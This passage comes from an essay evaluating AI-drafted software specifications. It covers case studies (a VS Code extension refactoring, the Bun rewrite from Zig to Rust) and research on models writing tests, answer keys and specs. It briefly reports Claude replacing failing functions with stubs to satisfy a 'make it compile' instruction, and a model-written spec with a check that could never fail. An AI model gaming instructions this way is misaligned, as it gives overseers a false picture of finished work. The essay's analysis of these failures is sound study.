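The strongest evidence for the whole argument is one very thorough piece of work. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a large change to a VS Code editor extension that provides an AI coding agent. The extension had 717,725 lines of code in 3,648 files, and Abenhaïm was its only developer.

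The extension killed a running AI request when the user closed the panel displaying it. Sometimes a memory bug turned the panel grey, and the user had to either wait without seeing anything or close the panel and lose the work. Abenhaïm wanted the request to keep running after the panel closed. Reopening the panel should restore the display and continue the live output, with nothing lost or repeated. Much of the program relied on the panel staying open for the whole request, so the change affected memory, storage, the order of events and communication between processes. Abenhaïm thought such a change would normally call for a rewrite.

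The initial request was roughly 400 words long and explained the bug, the desired result and even the behaviour of a new stop button. The button should appear only while the panel is hidden and the request is still running, and should stop responding after one click. After one exchange about scope, the agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a spec that covered 110 files, and Abenhaïm skimmed it.

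The agent then audited the spec against the source code in 14 cycles, each in a fresh session. It made about 85 corrections and found dependencies that widened the scope to 160 files. When the agent found nothing to correct in the fourteenth cycle, Abenhaïm froze the spec, which was by then 55 pages long. The agent first declined when asked to implement it, because a partial change would have left the program inconsistent. It then did the work in three segments, and a separate session fixed the errors that the compiler and unit tests reported. In another 17 cycles, the agent compared the code with the frozen spec and made 116 corrections, stopping after two clean cycles in a row.

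Nobody reviewed the code at any stage, and the program worked the first time anyone ran it. The existing unit tests showed no regression, and Abenhaïm observed no bugs in about thirty later sessions. The operation took three days and cost $2,430 in model use.

This supports much of the cost argument, since few people would audit a 55-page document against a program of this size 14 times. The money and time went mainly on auditing rather than writing. The 14 audits averaged 35 minutes, or about eight hours in total, while the initial coding took under two and a half hours. Abenhaïm argues that a defect in the spec "costs a paragraph to fix", whereas the same defect in the code requires a set of connected changes.

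The correction counts for individual cycles are a weaker basis for deciding when to stop. The formula above predicts a steady decline, but the first seven cycles made about 40 corrections and the next six about 45. (Abenhaïm could not recover the lists for five cycles and estimated five corrections for each, so 25 of the 85 are guesses.) The thirteenth cycle made eight corrections and added six files, and the next found nothing. The audits of the code were just as uneven, with two corrections in the fifth cycle, 13 in the eighth and ten in the fifteenth, just before the two clean ones. A low count was therefore a poor guide to how much remained to correct. The unevenness doesn't show that the audits failed, because a wider scope gives the agent more to check and corrections can introduce new faults.

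The finished change also touched 189 files rather than 160, which Abenhaïm explains was the planned scope at the time of the freeze. Both totals include 31 new files, so the additional 29 appear to have already existed when the agent audited the spec against the code. Some may have needed only trivial edits, but a clean audit had not identified every file that the work would touch.

Thirty sessions are also a small test for a program in which many events can happen in different orders. Thirty independent sessions would miss a fault that appears in one session in thirty about 36% of the time, and a fault that appears in one in a hundred about 74% of the time. Abenhaïm acknowledges that observing no bugs proves nothing about latent ones. The report also covers a single task without a comparison, and Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent. In the report's favour, Abenhaïm published the frozen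 spec and more than 1,500 pages of logs, and anyone can download the program and try the new behaviour.

### Checking against code and checking against intent

The 14 audits compared the spec with existing code. A spec is complete against the code when it covers everything in the current program that the change affects. It is complete against intent when the requester would accept every result that satisfies it, which means that C, as defined in the previous section, contains nothing outside A.

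Some questions about the refactoring show the difference. The last one is an invented example, which the request did not raise.

| Question | Where an agent could find the answer |
|---|---|
| Which parts of the program assume that the panel stays open? | The code |
| What else uses the component that displays live output? | The code |
| Should a request survive the closing of its panel? | The developer's request |
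| When should the stop button appear? | The developer's request |
| Should a hidden request stop by itself if nobody reopens it for a day? | Neither |

Repeated audits work well for the first two questions, because a careful reader of the code can settle them, and a fresh reading may catch what an earlier one missed. The agent might also choose a sensible answer to the last question. But another comparison with the code can't show whether Abenhaïm would agree with that answer, because the wanted behaviour didn't exist yet.

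Several circumstances kept this part of the problem small. Abenhaïm was the requester, the only developer and the judge of the result, so no one else's wishes could be missing from the spec. Abenhaïm had also put up with the bug, knew the program well enough to warn the agent about its pitfalls, and had already decided what should happen on the screen. Anyone could see most of the result by closing a panel and reopening it. Under these conditions, skimming the spec may have been reasonable.

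Abenhaïm still revised one interface decision after the release. The revision changed only one source file and its tests, which Abenhaïm takes as a possible sign of a clean architecture. The issue was evidently small, but none of the 31 audits had raised it in time, and there was no reason to expect them to. The code could match the spec, and the spec could fit the rest of the program, even if the requester preferred something else.

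Existing code also contains evidence about intent, so the boundary isn't perfectly sharp. In the order export example, every other download page in the shop might already check that the customer placed the order. An agent that compares the draft with the shop's code could notice this and propose the missing line. Coding agents may be able to recover past decisions about currencies, refunds and privacy in the same way, which gives them an advantage over someone who reads only the request.

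But code includes accidental behavior as well as deliberate choices. Microsoft's introduction to Spec Kit warns that if a team doesn't decide what it is building and why, the codebase becomes "the de-facto specification". Auditing a draft against code can lead to much the same result, since whatever the program happens to do looks like a requirement. For a new product, the agent has no code to consult. The reviewer can check whether the draft is consistent and compare it with similar products, but must still ask the requester about their particular wishes.

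### When the old program defines what is correct

The rewrite of Bun shows that the problem is much easier when a requester can point to the desired result. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, mainly to prevent a class of memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of Zig. Up to 64 instances of Claude worked on the rewrite at once, and it took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

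Sumner did prepare written instructions for translating the code. In about three hours of discussion with Claude, he produced a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude compiled a second document on how long each piece of data must stay in memory. But he relied on the old program and its test suite for what Bun should do. The tests are in TypeScript, so they can run against either version. They make about 1.39 million checks on one Linux system. Sumner merged the rewrite only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, with no test skipped or deleted.

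This gave the agents an oracle that came from neither them nor their spec. It was especially useful when they took instructions too literally. When asked to make every component compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which is clearly specification gaming. Sumner stopped this by adding a rule for the AI reviewers, but a program full of stubs would also have failed the tests.

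The test suite was still an incomplete list of what people wanted from Bun. By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all of which the team had fixed. In one, a step that should always have run was missing from release builds but not from the debug builds used in development. In another, a placeholder value cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the port had copied from the original.

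The tests could also be too strict. One required Bun to report an error, rather than crash, when it read a configuration file with 25,000 nested levels. The Rust version failed because it used less memory and read the file without difficulty, so this was a false rejection.

| | Abenhaïm's refactoring | Sumner's rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | New behaviour when a panel closes | The same behaviour in another language |
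| Reference for correct behaviour | A spec written by the agent; older tests for older behaviour | The old program and its test suite |
| Human reading of the code | None | Sumner read much of it beside the original |
| Time and model cost | Three days, $2,430 | 11 days, about $165,000 |
| Known problems afterwards | No bugs in about thirty sessions; one interface decision revised | 19 regressions, all fixed |

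The two counts of known problems in the last row are not comparable, so they don't show that the Bun rewrite went worse. It was a much larger change, and far more people used the result. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the Rust version inside Anthropic's Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. Wide use exposes faults that neither a million checks nor thirty quiet sessions would reveal.

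Sumner could accept the remaining gap partly because each regression had a fairly clear remedy. If the new version failed where the old one had worked, anyone could run both and see which behaviour to restore. The shop that is adding an order export has no old export to run. If the first file leaves out cancelled orders, the developers have no existing program to show them whether that is a fault, so they will have to ask the shop.

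## What models leave out and what they invent when they write criteria

No shop has a list of every export it would accept, so nobody can directly measure how far an AI-drafted spec falls short of such a list. Researchers instead give models small tasks with known right answers, so they can count both false acceptances and false rejections.

### Judging one result and sorting all of them

In their August 2026 study of models that write tests and answer keys, Chen and colleagues compared models' ability to judge with their ability to write criteria. A model that judges decides whether one candidate is acceptable, while a model that writes criteria has to produce something that sorts every candidate, such as a list of right answers or a set of tests. The shop's manager is judging when looking at one finished export, but whoever drafts the acceptance criteria has to cover every export an agent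 might build.

The models did both jobs on four kinds of task:

- 240 lists of 15 English words, each with a rule such as "contains a double letter". The model lists the words that fit the rule.
- The same exercise with whole numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3".
- 240 word meanings, for which the model lists every word with that meaning. WordNet, a database of English, supplies the right answers, but it lacks some real synonyms.
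- 164 short programming tasks, for which the model writes tests from a description in prose. Chen and colleagues then ran these tests on 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect solutions.

The lists were graded with a simple calculation or WordNet, and the programs with an extensive set of reference tests, so no model graded any of the answers.

The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. If C is the set of candidates that the model's criteria accept and A is the set of right answers, then

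F1 = 2 × |C ∩ A| / (|C| + |A|),

where the bars stand for the number of members. F1 is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. In the order export example, 35 implementations passed, the shop would have accepted 20, and 18 were in both sets, so the criteria score 36/55, or about 0.65.

For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues used four Qwen2.5 models, ranging in size from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and repeated parts of the study with models from other families. The Qwen2.5 models answered without reasoning at length first, and they judged better than they wrote on all four kinds of task. On the numbers, they scored 0.94 to 1.00 for judging and 0.66 to 0.79 for listing. On the words, scores rose with model size, from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. On average only 4.9 of the 15 words fitted the rule, so copying out the whole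 list would have scored nearly 0.5, about the same as the largest Qwen model's listing score.

The models understood the rules. When Chen and colleagues asked for the rule as a short program instead of a list of words, the three smaller Qwen models scored between 0.98 and 1.00. But the prompt had already stated the rule, so the model only had to translate it into code. People who ask for an order export don't usually supply a rule that separates good exports from bad ones. The programming tasks are closer to an export request, because the model has to work out from prose what the program should do.

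### Tests that reject correct programs

The largest differences appeared on the programming tasks.

| Model | Judging score (F1) | Correct solutions that its tests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.76 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.85 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.74 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.90 | 42% |
| GPT-5.1, without reasoning | 0.87 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without reasoning | 0.93 | 44% |

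The Qwen models' tests also rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong solutions, but this isn't impressive because they rejected most of the correct ones too. A second collection of 378 tasks gave similar results.

The judging scores look better than they are because F1 evidently favours leniency on this collection. About 63% of the solutions were correct, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.78, higher than two of the four Qwen models. A test suite that accepted everything would also have scored 0.78, well above the Qwen suites' 0.31 to 0.59. The low acceptance rates are a more solid finding because this bias doesn't affect them.

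Chen and colleagues attribute the rejections to requirements that the description never stated. One task is to split a string of brackets into separate balanced groups. The description doesn't mention malformed input, but the 14-billion-parameter model wrote a test that required an error for it. The reference solution doesn't raise one, so the suite rejected it.

Chen and colleagues' own repair experiment suggests that miscalculation was more common than invented requirements. The reference solution passed only 34 of the 164 suites that this model wrote. After they replaced each wrong expected value with the reference solution's output, it passed about 113. The remaining 51 or so all contained an invented requirement to raise an error. By this count, wrong values alone explain about 60% of the failures. The two causes can overlap, however. If the description doesn't cover empty lists, any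 particular value that a test expects for one is itself an invented requirement.

For AI-drafted specs, invented criteria matter more than the arithmetic, because acceptance criteria rarely include calculated outputs. Invented criteria may also have a different effect there, because a coding agent working from them would probably add the unrequested error to the program, which would then pass with behaviour nobody asked for.

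The repaired suites still caught about 95% of the wrong solutions, so the model had chosen inputs that exposed errors, even though it often got the expected outputs wrong. This supports the claim that models are good at suggesting edge cases, as long as someone else decides what should happen in them.

Chen and colleagues also discuss a contrary result from Konstantinou and colleagues, who found models better at writing a single check than at telling which existing checks were right. The two results are compatible if models can easily write one correct check but struggle to cover everything. Konstantinou and colleagues also found that models tend to write checks that match what the code does, including its faults.

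### Why a missing entry is hard to find

A reviewer could in principle correct a faulty list. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave models lists of synonyms to review. Some lists were correct, some had two words that didn't belong, and some were missing two words that did. The models could name words to remove or add.

| Reviewing model | Extra words caught | Missing words restored | Wrong additions per correct list |
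|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught extra words six to seven times as often as missing ones. The largest model restored more of the missing words, but mainly by adding many words to every list, including lists that were already correct.

We should expect such a difference even from a reviewer who can judge perfectly whether any single word belongs. The reviewer can find the extra words by going down the list and judging each entry, but has to think of a missing word before judging it. If two possible answer keys differ only on a word the reviewer never thinks of, the reviewer would get the same answers to every question under both keys and couldn't tell which was right.

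A reviewer who considers only some of the candidates may notice some omissions but can't rule out others. A total would help, since a reviewer who knows there are ten right answers and counts eight knows that two are missing, though not which two. A checklist of topics would help similarly. Chen and colleagues mention both aids but tested neither.

GPT-5.1, a stronger reviewer, did better on the word lists, catching 94% of the extra words and 64% of the missing ones. But it also proposed additions to 54% of the lists that were already correct. Chen and colleagues subtract these false alarms and conclude that GPT-5.1's success with omissions was indistinguishable from chance. This correction seems harsh, because GPT-5.1 had to name the particular missing word to get credit, while any addition to a correct list counted as a false alarm.

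The test gave GPT-5.1 all 15 candidate words, so the argument about words that never come to mind can't explain why it overlooked more than a third of the missing ones. More likely, the model didn't reliably apply the rule to every word in a single pass, as in the listing task. The argument about words that never come to mind probably matters more for the synonyms, where nobody supplied the candidates.

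In 43,227 AI-written school questions from real use, an automated grader flagged 316 omissions and only 33 wrong entries in the answer keys. But when it rechecked open-format questions it had failed, it failed them again only 25% of the time, so the ten-to-one ratio is at best a sign that omissions are more common than wrong entries.

Omissions in an answer key also lower the accuracy of a model trained with it. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on number tasks with a model-written key that contained 93% of the right answers. The trained model reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% when trained with the complete key. On the synonyms, where the model-written key contained about half of WordNet's answers, accuracy was 18.5 percentage points lower. That figure is less reliable because WordNet also omits some synonyms.

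### From missing answers to missing requirements

An omission makes an answer key too strict, but it usually makes a specification too lenient, as with the shop's missing rule about a customer's own orders. Developers tend to notice when criteria are too strict, because a working program fails a test. Lenient criteria are harder to notice because the faulty program passes.

Applying the review experiment to specifications is therefore an inference, but the argument about absence carries over fairly well. A spec is also a list, and it should contain every requirement the requester would endorse. A reader can check whether the shop wants each listed requirement, but no line prompts them to ask about other people's orders.

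The measured ratio of six or seven to one is much less likely to carry over to requirements, because it comes from two modest models reviewing synonyms. Some omissions may be easier to spot in requirements, since a criterion about refunds may remind a reader of partial refunds. Invented requirements may be harder to spot than wrong synonyms because they often sound sensible. The model tested in *Two Truths and A Lie?* never detected an unnecessary requirement.

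*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about specifications. Chen, Dai and colleagues had 15 models write preconditions and postconditions that a computer can check. A precondition states what must be true before a function (a small unit of a program) runs, and a postcondition states what must be true afterwards. These conditions are closer to acceptance criteria than ordinary tests are, because they give a rule for every input instead of a few worked examples.

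A specification passes only if it accepts every valid case in the collection and rejects every invalid one. The benchmark has 2,347 self-contained programming problems, with more than 200 checks each on average, and 500 real issues from open-source projects. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best result on the real issues, at 20.2%.

| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Self-contained problems | Issues in real projects |
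|---|---|---|
| Specification accepted every valid case | 84.8% | 37.4% |
| Specification rejected every invalid case | 47.5% | 57.2% |
| Specification did both | 41.8% | 20.2% |
| Model solved the problem itself | 91.3% | 45.8% |

On the self-contained problems, most of the faulty specifications were too lenient. In one problem, the program is given two lists of numbers and can swap the entries at the same position in each. It must find the fewest swaps that put both lists in increasing order, and the problem statement guarantees that this is possible. Another model, GPT-5-mini, wrote a precondition that checked types, lengths and ranges but left out the guarantee, so it accepted the lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. No swaps can put both of these lists in increasing order, because the two entries at each position always add up to 7, and the sums would have to increase if both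 lists did.

Some specifications were too strict. A model wrote a correct program to replace every dot in an internet address with "[.]", but its specification also required that the result contain no dots. Every correct result violates that requirement because "[.]" contains a dot.

Many of the omissions were less interesting than the one about the swaps. Of the invalid inputs the researchers categorised, 80% had the wrong type or format or were out of range. A real user requesting a program might not care whether the spec rules out text where the program expects a number. The pass mark is also strict. When *CodeSpecBench* gives partial credit for the cases a specification sorts correctly, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores 91.3% on the self-contained problems.

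The 20.2% is a poor estimate of how often a model understands what a project needs, because in the real projects the model also had to write code that attached its conditions to the running program. Missing or undefined components caused 33.4% of Claude's classified failures, and in another 12.4% the conditions never ran. Overly strict conditions caused 18.7%. When the researchers supplied the attaching code for 198 issues, Claude's pass rate on them rose from 50.5% to 62.6%, and GPT-5's rose from 21.7% to 61.1%. These issues were easier than average, because each already had a specification that passed, yet almost four in ten specifications still failed.

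A specification could also pass without being complete. The researchers read 50 of Claude's passing specifications for real projects and judged six to be weak. One contained a check that could never fail, because it accepted the result if a match was found "or True".

The test suites that models wrote were mostly too strict, while their conditions for self-contained problems were mostly too lenient. The form of the criteria may explain much of this difference. A single wrong expected value makes a suite reject every correct program, while a missing condition lets some incorrect results through without rejecting any correct ones. If so, the lenient pattern is more relevant to AI-drafted specs, which consist mainly of general rules. All the models in *CodeSpecBench* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well write fewer faulty conditions.

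### Drafts based on a complete source

The most favourable evidence comes from drafts that models wrote from a full source text. In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 turn 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety law into Gherkin specifications, which describe scenarios in the form "given … when … then", much like the criteria that Kiro writes. Ten students at the University of Ottawa rated the 60 resulting specifications, with two raters for each.

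The students judged the specification fully complete in 75% of the 120 ratings and mostly complete in another 19%. In the rest, they judged it somewhat incomplete, and nobody chose either of the two lowest grades. In 92% of the ratings, they thought the draft would save at least significant time.

The written comments are more critical. Eight reported a whole requirement missing, 13 a missing clause, and four a missing variant, such as a type of meat. Another 16 reported irrelevant or invented content. For example, the law requires inspectors to assume that a packaged liquid is at 20°C when they determine its quantity. Both raters objected when one draft added a scenario in which the system displays a warning and does not record a measurement at any other temperature.

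Another provision deals with food made abroad. If the label shows the name of the Canadian company responsible, the words "Imported by" or "Imported for", with their French equivalents, must normally come before the name. The draft left out these words, which were the point of the provision. Instead, it required the label to show the company's details, which this provision doesn't require.

The students reported omissions more often than inventions, the reverse of what the synonym experiment would suggest. They had the law in front of them, usually no more than a paragraph or two, so they could check the draft against it clause by clause and see what was missing. Someone who types a three-sentence request for a login system has no such text to check the draft against.

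The study also can't show how many omissions both raters missed, because it had no reference specification. Statistical tests found no reliable difference between the two raters' scores in each pair, but raters who give similar scores can still overlook the same missing clause.

Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the greater danger, because software can pass every test derived from an incomplete specification and still break the law. They expect people to catch invented content more easily, since people know that models make things up. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure it.

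### What reduced the errors

Some of the weaknesses that Chen and colleagues found disappear when a model reasons before it answers. With reasoning set to low, GPT-5.1's score for listing words rose from 0.67 to 0.98, almost the same as its judging score. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.96. This is probably because reasoning lets the model apply the rule to one word at a time.

Reasoning helped less reliably with test suites, where the model has no compact rule to apply. On 80 of the programming tasks, reasoning raised the share of correct solutions that Opus's tests accepted from 49% to 79%. For GPT-5.1, the share fell from 39% to 32%, a difference small enough to be chance. These were the newest models in the study, and later ones, such as the GPT-5.6 Sol in Abenhaïm's refactoring, may do better. Opus's improvement suggests that the 19% to 42% range may not be a permanent limit.

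Better instructions also helped somewhat. Across four prompts, the acceptance rate of the 14-billion-parameter model's tests ranged from 29% to 51%. Asking a model to check its own answers did not help. Chen and colleagues had each Qwen model produce ten lists, pooled the entries, and had the same model judge each one. The filtered lists were no better overall than a single attempt, partly because the ten lists together contained at most 55% of the right answers.

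A simple outside check worked much better. Chen and colleagues ran each test suite on one solution known to be correct and discarded the suite if it rejected that solution. For the Qwen models, the share of correct solutions that the tests rejected fell from 58–81% to at most 5%. However, only 20% to 39% of the suites passed the check. Correcting the wrong expected values, as in the repair experiment, saved many of the others. The error rates were low partly because Qwen models had also written the solutions. For one set of suites that passed, the rate rose from 1% to 6% on solutions from other model families.

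A team building a new feature usually has no correct program to use in this way. The shop could still prepare a correct export file by hand for one customer and check that it satisfies every criterion. This might expose an invented limit on file size. It wouldn't reveal that the rule about other people's orders is missing, because a correct file passes with or without the rule. To find that omission, the shop would need an incorrect file that contains someone else's order, and anyone who thinks of preparing one has already noticed the missing requirement.

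### Automatic checks for contradictions and gaps

Tools can also check a draft for faults before any code exists. According to Kiro's documentation, its optional check does this for feature specs but not for bug fixes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on the release in May 2026 and gave the example of a rule on page one that demands permanent deletion and a conflicting rule on page ten. Readers can easily miss such a conflict in a long document, but a solver compares the rules however far apart they are.

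Kiro cites two studies of vague instructions to argue for the check. Larbi and colleagues (2025) made clear prompts ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and the share of programs that worked at the first attempt fell by 20 to 40%. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models silently fill in requirements that a prompt leaves out. Such prompts were about twice as likely to give worse results when the model or wording changed, because different models fill the gaps differently. Both studies support the idea that gaps make results worse, but neither shows that an automatic check finds them.

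As a simplified example, suppose the shop's spec has two criteria for a customer with *n* orders. If *n* is between 1 and 9,999, the file downloads at once. If *n* is greater than 10,000, the customer receives a link by email. The solver looks for a value of *n* that satisfies neither condition and finds two, 0 and 10,000. It can also look for contradictions by searching for a situation in which two conditions both hold but their required responses can't both happen.

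This search covers every situation that the formal version can describe, but no others. The two criteria refer to the number of orders but not to who placed them, so no value of *n* would reveal the leak of other people's data. The solver would report the set as complete once someone had handled the cases of 0 and 10,000 orders.

The language model that rewrites the criteria before the solver sees them could still supply the missing rule. It can introduce new subjects, as it did with the rule about active leases, and many published examples of online shops presumably restrict downloads to the account holder. But a model that can add a missing requirement can also add one that nobody wants. Breaux and Singhal describe the same tendency in research on generated scenarios, which can include assumptions about data that were not in the original user stories.

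Breaux and Singhal also doubt that models can know much about needs that people never write down. Some stakeholders don't realise that they have relevant knowledge, and others can't put it into words, so little of it reaches the text models learn from. They cite evidence that models answer questions less accurately when their training data contained fewer relevant documents, and they expect models to do poorly on this kind of knowledge. The shop's merged accounts are an example.

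Checks for completeness are more reliable when an outside source lists what a document must contain. Breaux and Singhal mention research on checking agreements about the processing of personal data. European law sets out the terms that such an agreement must include, so a program can report any that are missing. A team writing its own specs can use a standing list of topics, such as permissions, empty results, deletion and very large files, as a partial substitute for an outside source. Somebody then has to address each listed topic that a spec leaves out, but the list only helps with topics the team thought to put on it.

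## Whether a complete specification is as long as the program

Most of these remedies make the specification longer. If a team kept adding lines until the document settled everything that matters, it might end up with a text as detailed as the program, and cheap drafting would have saved little work. The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argued this in March 2026 in the Haskell for all post *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*. The argument has three steps:

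1. To get a working program reliably from an agent, a document must settle every choice the agent might otherwise get wrong.
2. A text that precise turns into code, or into English so structured and formal that it strongly resembles code.
3. Writing such a text takes as much work as writing the program, so the specification saves no labour.

Gonzalez also rejects the idea that writing a spec makes people think harder about the work, arguing that a company that adopts specs to deliver faster won't give anyone time for that thinking.

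### What Symphony's specification contains

Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, a program from OpenAI that takes open tasks from Linear, an online task tracker, and keeps a coding agent working on each one. OpenAI published it as a spec with a reference version in the programming language Elixir, and suggested that users have their own agents build it in any language. Gonzalez measured the spec at one sixth the size of the Elixir version.

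Much of it does read like code. One section lists 14 fields to store for each agent session, another contains a startup routine in pseudocode, and a third gives a formula for how many milliseconds to wait before retrying a failed task:

delay = min(10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum).

With the default maximum of five minutes, the waits are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and then five minutes each time. The same rule in a programming language would be about as long.

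But most users probably don't need this exact formula. Someone who wants Symphony to retry failed tasks would likely be just as happy with waits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds. The formula rules out such programs, so it may add false rejections while excluding few programs that anyone would refuse. Another section repeats the configuration settings, with a note that this is intentional and helps coding agents work quickly. The repetition adds length but no new condition. A shorter spec could have accepted just as many good programs.

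The spec may also resemble code because of how it was written. In frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, the engineer who built the tool describes starting from the reference implementation and extracting its useful concepts into text. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026), OpenAI's own account, says the spec came before the Elixir version, but it also describes earlier working versions of Symphony. In both accounts, a working program existed before the spec, so the spec is likely to keep that program's fields and formulas whether or not a user needs them.

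### The Haskell trial and later attempts

Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, which Gonzalez had Claude fix. The program then ran without error messages, but the agent it started made no progress on the sample task of creating a blank repository. Gonzalez concluded that even this spec doesn't reliably produce a working program, and warned that extending it further would recreate a Borges story in which mapmakers draw a map as large as the empire and later generations abandon it as useless.

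The Haskell program may have satisfied every line of the spec and still been useless because the spec lacked a requirement, or it may have broken a requirement already in the spec. The second would be implementation drift, where the agent building the program departs from the spec, and a longer spec might not have helped. Gonzalez doesn't establish which happened. The version of the spec that OpenAI reproduced in April requires Symphony to stop and retry any session that has produced no events for a set time, five minutes by default. The program broke this rule if it let a session hang without producing events, but the rule didn't apply if the session kept producing events without making progress.

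Some readers blamed the choice of Haskell, which is less common than languages such as Python. Gonzalez replied that trouble with Haskell would suggest that agents can't reliably generalise beyond their training data. Even if he is right, this is a limitation of particular agents, and the amount of detail a spec needs would vary between models.

OpenAI reports better results. Kotliarskyi and colleagues write that Codex, the company's coding agent, built the Elixir version in one attempt and then succeeded in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python. They don't say what counted as success, and the builds may be no more recent than Gonzalez's. They also used the results to find ambiguities in the spec, so some of the builds helped fix it.

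Abenhaïm's refactoring, which used a later model, worked on the first run, but that was due to repeated audits of the code as well as to precise text. Gonzalez's single failed build with an early 2026 agent is weak evidence about what later agents can do.

### Dijkstra and the YAML standard

Gonzalez supports the second step with a passage from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who doubted that instructing machines in ordinary language would make people's lives simpler. Dijkstra argued that changing the interface between a person and a machine can change the total amount of work as well as how it is divided, because communicating across the interface is also work. A bad choice of interface can therefore increase the work on both sides. He cited the history of mathematics as evidence, saying it stalled while it relied on words and pictures and advanced once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz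 and Boole gave it symbols.

That is a good argument for formal notation, but a spec can be formal without being a program. In a discussion of the Haskell for all post, a reader on the forum Lobsters quoted Dijkstra's view that a solid product consists of "a program, a functional specification, and a proof" that the program meets the specification. The proof would be pointless if the program and the specification were the same text.

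The history of algebra also suggests that prose may have to be longer than code to be as precise, since symbols made mathematics shorter as well as more exact. In LeadDev's *Can you trust the spec?* (2026), the computational social scientist Jacy Reese Anthis says that if English were precise enough for production software, it would be as good as code "but probably take a lot longer to explain".

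A specification is sometimes longer than the program it describes. A developer in the Lobsters discussion had an agent build a prototype from a detailed AI-assisted spec, cleaned up the result, and found that the code was shorter than the spec. The developer still thought the spec had saved time, because it exposed problems before anyone built the wrong thing. Length is a rough measure, because a program can call a large existing library in a single line.

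Gonzalez's other example is YAML, a text format that many programs use for their settings. YAML has an extremely detailed standard and a suite of conformance tests, yet most software that reads it still doesn't follow the standard fully. So a detailed spec does not guarantee a correct program. But these programs violate requirements already in the standard, and the tests can identify many of the violations. The example therefore gives little reason to think that the YAML standard is too short, or that a longer spec would have made the Haskell build succeed.

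### A specification as a set of acceptable programs

Wayne (2026), in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, disputes the second step. A spec corresponds to a set of possible programs, and a piece of code is one member of that set. If the set has more than one member, the spec and the code differ. Wayne calls a spec "sufficient" when its writer would be satisfied with any reasonable program in the set. In the earlier notation, C then lies inside A.

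In Wayne's example, a business person asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. An agent could build a phone app, a command-line script or a large corporate system, and the person would reject many of these. Adding that the tool should be a text box on a website excludes most of them. The spec still doesn't state the conversion factor, which could be 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. For a marathon of 26.2 miles, a factor of 1.6 gives 41.9 kilometres and 1.609 gives 42.2. If the person is happy with either result, the spec can leave the factor out.

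A sufficient spec can be shorter than the program. Suppose that building a program involves 20 independent yes-or-no choices, which allow 2^20, or about a million, possible programs. The code has to settle all 20 choices. If the requester cares about only five of them, the spec has to settle only those five, which leaves 2^15, or 32,768, acceptable programs. The spec needs to be as detailed as the code only if the requester cares about all 20 choices.

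Specs are also shorter when they describe a result without saying how to compute it. MIT course notes call such specs declarative, as opposed to operational. For example, the condition "only orders that this customer placed" is short, however much code it takes to enforce.

The standard for the programming language JavaScript saves length by omitting detail, some of which matters to users. As another reader in the Lobsters discussion explained, the standard is so detailed that researchers have partly succeeded in deriving a working interpreter from it. But it doesn't say how to reclaim unused memory, so a production engine needs a great deal of code that the standard doesn't describe. Some of the missing detail can be left to the engine's developers, because users don't care which method an engine uses, but users would still refuse an engine that kept running out of memory.

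Wayne concedes in a footnote to the reply that "any program" means only good-faith attempts, which excludes a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. The spec doesn't forbid the mining, so the written criteria are still incomplete and the requester relies on the builder to be reasonable. This is the weak thesis from earlier. Relying on the builder fails when an agent games its instructions, as Claude did when it filled Bun with stubs. Wayne also accepts that programmers will still have to write specs, because attempts to get business people to write formal ones have failed.

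In the converter example, Wayne also says that the spec was comprehensive enough if the business person is happy with whatever Claude makes. But Wayne's own definition requires every reasonable program in the set to be acceptable, and the person has seen only one. The difference matters when a team discards the code and has an agent rebuild it from the same spec.

It can also be hard to tell when a spec has become sufficient. Prinz Software's *The Spec-Code Gap*, a response to Wayne, starts with an instruction to calculate the total price of an order. The next version applies discounts before tax, so a $100 order with a $20 coupon and 10% tax comes to $88 instead of $90. The last version keeps shipping separate and rounds to the nearest cent, and Prinz Software treats it as sufficient. Yet if three items cost $1.004 each after tax, rounding each item gives $3.00 while rounding the total gives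 $3.01, a difference that may not matter to most shops but might matter to an accountant.

### What happens to the choices left open

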